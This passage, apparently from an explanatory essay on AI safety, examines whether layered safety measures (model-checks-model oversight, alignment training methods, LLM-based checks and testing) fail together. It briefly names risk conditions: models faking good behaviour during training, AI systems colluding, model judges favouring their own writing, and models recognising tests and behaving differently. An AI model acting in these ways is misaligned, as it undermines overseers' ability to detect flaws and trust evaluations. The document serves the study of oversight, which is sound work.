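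Asking a model for an unconventional solution, or asking it to reason step by step, hardly changed which tests it failed. Using a different model helped more. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed, where a second opinion would be most useful. Most of the twelve models were small or old, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the exact percentages may not apply to the best current systems.

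Five similar programs from a good model can be better than five different ones from mediocre models. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, groups of five programs from a single model were correct 94% of the time, more often than mixed groups, even though they gained less from voting. This is probably because strong models produced more programs that passed the basic tests, and so supplied more of the single-model groups.

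These experiments concern writing programs, while oversight mostly involves judging someone else's work. Goel and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes models share when judging. They needed a measure that corrects for chance, because two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. According to Ghanem's summary, they found that models' errors are becoming more similar as the models become more capable, and they argue that this undermines the use of models to oversee other models. Ghanem also cites evidence that models recognise and favour their own writing when they act as judges.

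Ghanem proposes a way to measure the problem for a particular pair of models. Testers plant flaws from an unrelated source, then compare the share of these that the checking model misses with the share it misses of the first model's own flaws. If it misses 10% of the planted flaws and 37% of the first model's, the ratio is 3.7, the same as in the opening example with a correlation of 0.3. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Software standards have usually relied instead on organisational separation, such as hiring a different company to do the checking. But two separate companies can still use the same model, or models trained on much the same text.

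A person can lose independence too, for example by reading the model's verdict before forming an opinion. Ghanem suggests that conventional analysis programs and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of flaws they cover, because they don't learn from the same text as the models. Ghanem hypothesizes that models from the same source fail together across writing, defending and attacking software, but nobody has yet measured this directly.

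### Which alignment methods fail together

Several organisations defend layers because no single method is good enough. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by a large group of experts, concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs." Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to technical safety, by Shah and colleagues, proposes defence in depth against misuse and two lines of defence against misaligned models. Training should make the model pursue what its developers intend, and monitoring and access controls should limit the damage if training fails.

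Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, accept this case for layers and ask whether the layers would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven alignment methods, most of which are ways of training a model, against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Safety costs more than developers are willing to pay.
- Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
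- Models learn early to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging work is no easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The most common method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In Dung and Mai's table, it is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, all except cost and collusion. Counting how many of those five also threaten each other method gives a rough idea of what a second layer would add:

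| Method added to training on human ratings | Shared conditions (of 5) |
|---|---|
| Training on an AI system's ratings | 5 |
| Training a strong model with a weaker one's supervision | 5 |
| Debate | 4 |
| Changing the model's internal representations | 2 |
| Iterated amplification, in which a person splits tasks among AI helpers | 1 |
| Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals | 0, with 1 unclear |

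The cheapest additions overlap completely with what developers already do. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI overlap least, but Dung and Mai expect both to be very expensive or to greatly reduce performance. They consider debate and changes to internal representations a promising pair because only one of the seven conditions, that good behaviour doesn't carry over, clearly threatens both. Whether developers can combine the two in practice is an open question.

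The counts are much weaker evidence than the programming experiments. They come from argument, not measurement, and they give every condition equal weight, although some may be far more likely than others. Some of the judgements are also debatable. Dung and Mai's table lists iterated amplification as safe from both deception and collusion, but they write in the accompanying text that its AI helpers may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory. They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which make up much of what companies mean by layers, and suggest that these may add protection because they work differently.

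### Checks with part of their logic in prompts

A check built on a language model is software, but part of its logic is in the prompt, the written instructions the model receives. An instruction such as "If the request is ambiguous, ask for clarification" works like a branch in a program, but ordinary measures of code complexity don't count it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, tried to measure both the code and the prompt. They calculated 52 measures for each of 118 components from 18 public projects built on language models. As signs of difficulty, they used the number of parts that developers had to fix repeatedly, the number of months in which the component was changed, and the number of people who changed it.

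They kept a measure only if it was related to all three signs after they controlled for code length. Ten of the 52 measures passed.

| Measure | Average correlation, controlling for length |
|---|---|
| Stores of memory or history | 0.40 |
| Places where the program calls a language model | 0.38 |
| Share of prompt instructions that are conditional | 0.27 |
| Number of separate prompts | 0.23 |
| Branches in the code (did not pass) | 0.06 |

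The last row repeats El Emam and colleagues' 2001 finding that a common measure of complexity mostly reflects size. Counting branches was more informative for prompts than for code. In general, the successful measures count how many different things a component has to manage. The two strongest measures also worked on 20 components from six other projects.

Adding a model-based check to a system increases at least two of these numbers, because the check calls a model and needs a prompt. A system with more such checks will therefore probably need more maintenance. However, components with more "must" and "never" instructions in their prompts tended to need slightly less maintenance, perhaps because clear limits make behaviour easier to predict. The correlations are modest, and Xu and colleagues measured maintenance, not security, so they give no estimate of how often an extra check introduces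 a vulnerability.

### Testing layers together

An AI system may have caused no serious harm because it isn't yet capable of it, rather than because the layers around it are good. In that case, the layers haven't faced the cases that would show whether they work. Testing can't easily provide this evidence. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers need about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The demands also have to resemble those the system will meet in use, which is difficult for models that don't exist yet.

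Testing whether two layers fail together is more practical when failures are common. In 500 test cases, two independent checks that each miss 10% would both miss about five of the same cases. If their misses had a correlation of 0.3, they would both miss about 18. A company could detect that difference with a fairly small test, but it would learn much less about rare failures, or about a model that recognises the test and behaves differently.
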